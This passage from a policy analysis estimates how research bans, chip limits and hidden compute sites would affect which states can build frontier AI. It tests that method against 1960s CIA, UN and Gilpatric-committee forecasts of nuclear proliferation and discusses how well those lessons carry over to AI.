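Costs would also fall more slowly. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, and Tadepalli's estimates give a rough idea of the effect. Each time the total amount of research done so far doubles, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient. With research staff growing about 2.4-fold a year, that total doubles in about ten months. If effort dropped to a tenth and stayed there, the next doubling would take nearly twelve years.

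That calculation assumes that researchers rarely duplicate each other's work. If they often do, losing most of them matters less. For example, if doubling the effort speeds up progress by only about 40%, the same cut would still allow a sixfold gain in efficiency over ten years, or about 1.2-fold a year.

If hardware kept improving 1.3-fold a year, the combined *f* would then be about 1.4 to 1.6 instead of 3 or 4. The state with $0.3 billion would wait six to nine years for the $5 billion capability, compared with two or three without a ban. If the ban also stopped chips from getting cheaper, the wait would be at least fifteen years. These estimates rest on a guess and an uncertain model, but if they are roughly right, restricting research could delay access far more than raising the price of chips would.

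A ban would leave existing chips and models in place. Barnett points out that nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, and that the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte. Outsiders would therefore start from the best open-weight models available when the ban began, which would be only months behind the frontier. They would also have years of published ideas to try, and they could get better results from an old model by running it for longer on each problem.

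As the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, smaller sites are enough to develop it. Koopmanschap and Barten call the compute level at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They argue that below that level inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones, but could no longer reliably find hidden sites. Barnett describes the extreme case, in which one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on compute become unworkable.

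The waiting-time formula also works for compute, using only the rate of algorithmic progress. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, near the limit of what satellites reliably detect, could do about a twentieth of Grok 3's training run in two months. It could train a model as good as Grok 3 in that time after 3.3 years of algorithmic progress at Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year. The wait would be 1.3 years at Epoch AI's tenfold rate and sixteen years at the 1.2-fold rate that might remain under a ban.

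So limits on research could delay the breaking point for a long time if they worked as well as Scher hopes. Koopmanschap and Barten list this as a question for future study. Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

Limits on chips might also slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. About half of the recent methods that Scher discusses needed fewer than eight H100s, so small groups could still make progress, but perhaps mostly through modest improvements. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds moderate evidence that restricting algorithms without restricting compute would be ineffective, because many past improvements gave larger gains when developers used more compute.

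AI that can do research would weaken limits aimed at people, because interviews and criminal penalties deter only human researchers. If such a model were already public when a ban began, the amount of research done outside the agreement would depend mainly on how many chips outsiders had to run it, and the cut to 1–10% would be much harder to achieve.

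## Testing the method on old nuclear forecasts

In the 1960s, American and United Nations experts estimated how many more countries could afford nuclear weapons. They compared the estimated cost of a weapons program with what governments could spend, much as an analyst today would count the states able to pay for frontier AI. Enough time has passed to compare their lists with the states that built nuclear weapons.

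### The prices in the 1963 intelligence estimate

By June 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies forecast the spread of nuclear weapons over the next ten years in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). The government did not release parts of it until 2026.

The cheapest program in the cost annex would make one or two plutonium weapons a year, to be delivered by existing bombers or modified airliners. It would cost $140–180 million up to the first test and $20–30 million a year after that. About half of the initial cost would go to basic research facilities, and the rest to plutonium and weapon design. A program making 15–30 weapons a year would cost $600–700 million up to the first test, then $70–100 million a year.

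A force meant to deter a superpower cost far more. The agencies estimated that France had spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear program by the end of 1962, at least two-thirds of it for military purposes. They expected the French strike force, with its bombers and missile submarines, to take 3–4% of gross national product (GNP, which is usually close to GDP) by 1967–70.

The agencies judged that eight more countries had the physical and financial resources to build usable weapons within the decade: China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany. They thought Canada could test a device one or two years after deciding to, while Italy and Japan would need five or six.

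They did not expect most of the eight to try. In their view, only China had started a weapons program, and Israel would probably attempt one unless outsiders stopped it. They expected political determination and strategic aims to matter more than wealth or technical skill. Others in Washington were more alarmed. That year, President Kennedy warned of as many as 25 new nuclear states within a decade, while a Defense Department memo predicted eight (Knox and Squassoni 2021).

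### The United Nations' count of seven

Twelve experts, each from a different country, wrote the United Nations' *Effects of the Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) for the Secretary-General in 1967. China had tested a bomb by then, so there were five nuclear powers. The experts estimated the cost of two nuclear forces that a sixth country might build.

| Force | What it included | Cost over ten years | Cost per year |
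|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 100 plutonium warheads, 30–50 bombers, 50 medium-range missiles | $1.7 billion | $170 million |
| Small, high-quality | 20–30 thermonuclear weapons, 100 intermediate-range missiles, two missile submarines, 10–15 bombers | $5.6 billion | $560 million |

Warheads made up only about $200 million of the modest force's cost, and aircraft and missiles made up nearly all the rest. The experts doubted that any country would stop at a force that size. They expected a new nuclear power to want missiles that were harder to destroy, and noted that Britain and France would each have spent over $8 billion by 1969.

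The UN experts estimated a much lower cost for warheads than the CIA did. They put the total for ten warheads, made over ten years, at $104 million. By the CIA's estimate, a country that ran the minimum program for ten years after its first test would have spent $340–480 million on ten to twenty weapons. Part of the gap arises because the UN experts assumed the country already had a nuclear industry, whereas the CIA's figure includes the research facilities.

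The UN report also gives the share of GNP that existing nuclear powers spent on their nuclear forces. The American share fell from 2.4% in 1962 to 1.2% in 1967, and Britain's fell from 0.7% to 0.3% over roughly the same years. France's was 0.7% in the early 1960s, and the experts expected 0.9% for 1965–70. That was about a quarter of what the CIA had forecast for the end of that period, though the two may not have counted quite the same things. The count of states for AI uses shares of 0.4%, 1% and 2%, which all fall within this range, though the American 2.4% paid for the largest nuclear force in the world.

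To decide who could pay, the UN experts compared their two prices with national defense budgets, mostly for 1964. They concluded that about seven countries without nuclear weapons could find $170 million a year without diverting a major part of their technical resources. They didn't name the seven, but their table of budgets identifies them as West Germany, India, Canada, Italy, Poland, Sweden and the Netherlands. (An annex to the same report says six, which would leave out the Netherlands.)

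The experts thought the same seven states could also afford the more expensive force, at $560 million a year. This seems generous, since that sum was 72% of Sweden's entire defense budget. Of the states considered, the seven were exactly those whose total defense budgets exceeded the force's yearly cost.

Using defense budgets also excluded Japan, which the CIA had included. Japan spent $427 million on defense, less than Belgium did, so it fell below the UN's cutoff. But it spent about $1 billion on education and could clearly have afforded a larger military.

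### The 1965 committee's warning

After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, President Johnson asked a group of former officials, scientists and businessmen how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, chaired by the former deputy defense secretary Roswell Gilpatric, reported in January 1965. The committee observed that people around the world increasingly believed a country could build the bomb with modest industrial resources, but it gave no cost figures and asked mainly who would want the bomb.

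The committee feared that if India or Japan built a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic) would probably follow, and that it would be unrealistic to expect West Germany not to build one. It thought this spread might begin within months.

It also recommended ways to weaken countries' motives for building nuclear weapons. It said the United States should seek a worldwide treaty, offer India protection against nuclear attack if India gave up the bomb, and reaffirm its promise to defend Japan. The United States should also prepare economic penalties strong enough to make a government reverse a decision to build the bomb. Three years later, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature, in which members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

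### Who built the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that had tested them by 1964, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built some, probably from the late 1970s, and later dismantled them. The table compares each list with what happened.

| List | Built the bomb | Did not | Later builders it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1963: eight states able to build | China, India, Israel | Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa |
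| Committee, 1965: six states it feared | India, Israel, Pakistan | Egypt, Japan, West Germany | North Korea, South Africa |
| UN, 1967: seven states able to pay | India | Canada, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, West Germany | Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa |

The CIA's list did better than the last column suggests, because it covered only ten years. Only two of the eight countries on the list built a bomb in that time, and no country outside it did. India is not counted because its first test came in May 1974, eleven months after the ten years ended.

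The committee chose the countries on its list by their motive to build nuclear weapons, and half of its names were right, compared with one in seven on the UN's list. But the committee got the order of events wrong. Israel probably had a weapon by 1967, before India, and Pakistan started its program in 1972, two years before India's test. The committee was also trying to prevent what it described, so its three wrong names may be partly due to the success of the policies it recommended.

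The rich states that did not build nuclear weapons had enough money to do so. West Germany spent about $385 million on civilian nuclear research between 1956 and 1962, at least twice what the CIA estimated a first bomb would cost. Canada needed the least time of all eight countries to build a bomb, but never built one. The CIA's analysts attributed such decisions to domestic or foreign opposition, cost and the lack of a strong reason to go ahead. The United States had promised to defend Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany, and West Germany had pledged in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons.

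The UN's count missed poor countries that built nuclear weapons, mainly because it assumed a more capable force than they needed. Israel spent $280 million on defense in 1964, so the UN's figure of $170 million a year would have taken 60% of that. The CIA's minimum program would have taken 7–11% once it was running. A state that fears its neighbors can settle for a few bombs and the aircraft it already has, but the UN experts had assumed that every state would want more than that.

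The UN's own table can be used to count the countries that could afford a cheaper program. Suppose a state will spend a tenth of its defense budget on the bomb, roughly what analysts assume for Pakistan today. If it takes seven years to reach a first test, the CIA's minimum program costs $20–26 million a year in that period, about the same as the later running cost. At $20 million a year, a state needs a defense budget of $200 million. The table has 26 countries with budgets above that, 22 of which did not have nuclear weapons at the time.

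Those 22 include India, Israel and Pakistan, so using the lower price identifies two builders that the UN missed. It also adds many states that never built a bomb, such as Belgium, Norway and Switzerland, bringing the number of such states to nineteen. It still misses South Africa, whose budget was only $160 million, and North Korea, which is not in the table. No price would have separated the builders from the rest, because Pakistan's defense budget was smaller than Argentina's and hardly larger than Denmark's.

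### What explains the rest

States with low GDP have built the bomb. Joshua Pollack's *Bombs and Dollars* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017) lists the GDP of ten countries in the year each first tested a nuclear device or could have tested one. Israel's economy in 1967 was the smallest, at $16.8 billion in 1990 dollars, about two-thirds the size of North Korea's in 2006. The American economy in 1945 was almost a hundred times larger than Israel's. Pollack concludes that resources are not the key, but his list contains only countries that succeeded, so it can't show whether a larger economy makes a country more likely to try.

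Statistical studies that also include countries that abstained do find some effect. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to a weapon into three stages and estimated what made countries move from one to the next. Proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great power's protection and weak ties to the world economy. Development is a different measure from total GDP. Israel, for example, had a small economy but many trained scientists.

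The finding about trade complicates applying this research to AI. If states that trade little are more willing to defy others, the states most inclined to pursue an AI project in defiance of others may be among those least able to earn the dollars to buy chips.

It is doubtful that such results help much with prediction. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, found that few of the variables in this literature explain past proliferation well and even fewer improve forecasts. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tested its model by "predicting" past years. The model did better with social factors added than with technical factors alone, although the laboratory acknowledged that the model was not perfectly calibrated.

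Researchers also disagree about the effect of the NPT. A summary from the think tank CSIS lists Singh and Way, along with Jo and Gartzke (2007), among the studies of why states want the bomb, with reasons including rivalries and military disputes. It reports that studies of the treaty itself have reached varied results. The states that sign most readily may be those that never wanted a bomb, so a low rate of proliferation among members doesn't prove that membership caused it.

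Leaders have sometimes described the decision in the same terms. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) quotes a Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s who said a bomb would be "stupid" because "we have no threats". It also quotes Zulfikar Ali Bhutto of Pakistan, who said in 1974 that his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear program if it had enough conventional arms. Pakistan's program was already two years old by then, so Bhutto was presumably bargaining for weapons, but he was still bargaining over security and used the cost of the bomb as part of his argument for getting help.

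Even a government that wants the bomb and can pay for it may fail. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans finds that at least half of the weapons projects started since 1970 definitively failed, and that the successful ones usually took far longer than planned. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he argues that the slowdown came as developing countries replaced developed ones among the states trying, and he attributes it to management more than economics. In his account, projects do badly when leaders interfere instead of giving scientists room to work, which happens more in states where few rules restrain the ruler.

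A review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes two of Hymans's cases. In China, Nie Rongzhen ran the program with little interference and produced a bomb after about half a decade. In Yugoslavia, Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's 1974 test, but they never built one. North Korea fits the theory less well. Its government is one of the most intrusive in the world, and most of its nuclear tests came after Hymans published his book. Meddling may delay nuclear projects more than it prevents them.

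Economic capacity therefore works best as a minimum requirement. The CIA's analysts thought Egypt could not build a bomb by itself within ten years, however much it wanted one, and they were right. But the minimum was low enough for Israel and Pakistan to meet, and among countries that meet it, wealth does little to predict which will build a bomb.

### Whether the lesson carries over to AI

Eight states besides the United States and China could pay for a $25 billion frontier project with 1% of GDP. Between one and three of them would go ahead if they did so at the same rate as the UN's seven candidates or the CIA's eight. AI differs from the bomb in several ways that affect how many states can pay or how many of those would want to.

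The most important difference between AI projects and nuclear programs is revenue. A government can't sell the use of its warheads, but leading AI companies recover much of what they spend. Counting the full cost of an AI project therefore underestimates how many states could afford one. Ten states could pay for a $25 billion project with 1% of GDP. If states could recover half the cost from customers, 19 could pay the rest with the same share of GDP.

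A covert project can't sell access to its models without exposing itself, and most foreign customers would avoid a defiant one. A state running either kind of project could still use the models at home, where they might raise productivity and tax revenue, but only after the government had paid for the chips.

Revenue also weakens the reason so many rich states gave up the bomb. Brazil's minister could dismiss nuclear weapons because his country had no enemies, but a country without enemies may still want AI for its economy, so the nuclear rate of one to three in eight may be too low for AI. But a state that wants AI for economic reasons can usually buy access to someone else's model for far less than its own project would cost. It would also lose more from sanctions than a state that wants AI for its survival.

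Civilian nuclear power is a partial parallel to commercial AI. The UN experts expected power reactors to produce enough plutonium for thousands of bombs a year by 1980, and they noted that weapons were getting cheaper as knowledge spread. Yet only five more states have built a bomb since 1967, counting both Israel and South Africa. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a 2017 article in *International Security*, argues that civilian programs increase a country's technical capacity but that people overstate the link to weapons. Commercial AI is closer to dangerous AI than a power station is to a bomb, because the same model can serve both purposes, so a state with a large AI industry would have less left to build to get a dangerous system.

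Private companies also pay for AI, which they never did for the bomb. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought an AI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, about $80 billion a year, would be effectively beyond the private sector. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are together spending about nine times that amount in 2026, though much of that spending serves ordinary customers. A government that can direct companies to share their chips and staff needs much less public money, so a count based on what it can raise itself is too low.

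Private investment changes few of the results. Most of the companies with enough chips are in the United States, which passes every test of ability to pay anyway. Elsewhere, private investors could make a project cheaper for the government, but they would probably withdraw if the project would break an international ban. A more serious problem is that counting only states leaves out the few companies that could pay for a frontier project themselves. These companies depend on some government's permission, so a treaty between states could still bind them.

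The count is also too low because states can copy others' work, at least for capabilities that someone has published or failed to protect. Stolen centrifuge designs saved Pakistan years of research, but it still had to build the plant and enrich the uranium. A state that obtains a trained AI model pays only to run it, though the copy doesn't give the state the means to train the next model.

Finally, no event marks success in AI as a test does for a bomb. Levin and Maas acknowledged that there was no clear threshold for a Manhattan-scale AI project. A test is an imperfect marker even for nuclear weapons, since Israel has never confirmed one and the CIA expected China to need about two years to turn its first device into a weapon. Still, a state can stop once it has a bomb, while an AI project has to keep spending to stay at the frontier. A count based on a single year's budget therefore overstates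 how many projects could stay there.

An agreement could set its own limit, such as the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs that Scher and colleagues proposed. Inspectors would then know what counts as a violation, and analysts would know what to price. But exceeding the limit would be little evidence that the violator had gained anything useful.

Without a threshold, analysts can also repeat the mistake that the UN experts made with Israel. The experts estimated the cost of the force that a great power would want, but Israel, a small state under threat, settled for less. An analyst who counts only the states able to spend $25 billion a year assumes that no government will settle for a cheaper AI project. A government that wants help with cyberattacks or weapons design might accept a model a year or two behind the leaders, and far more states could afford that.
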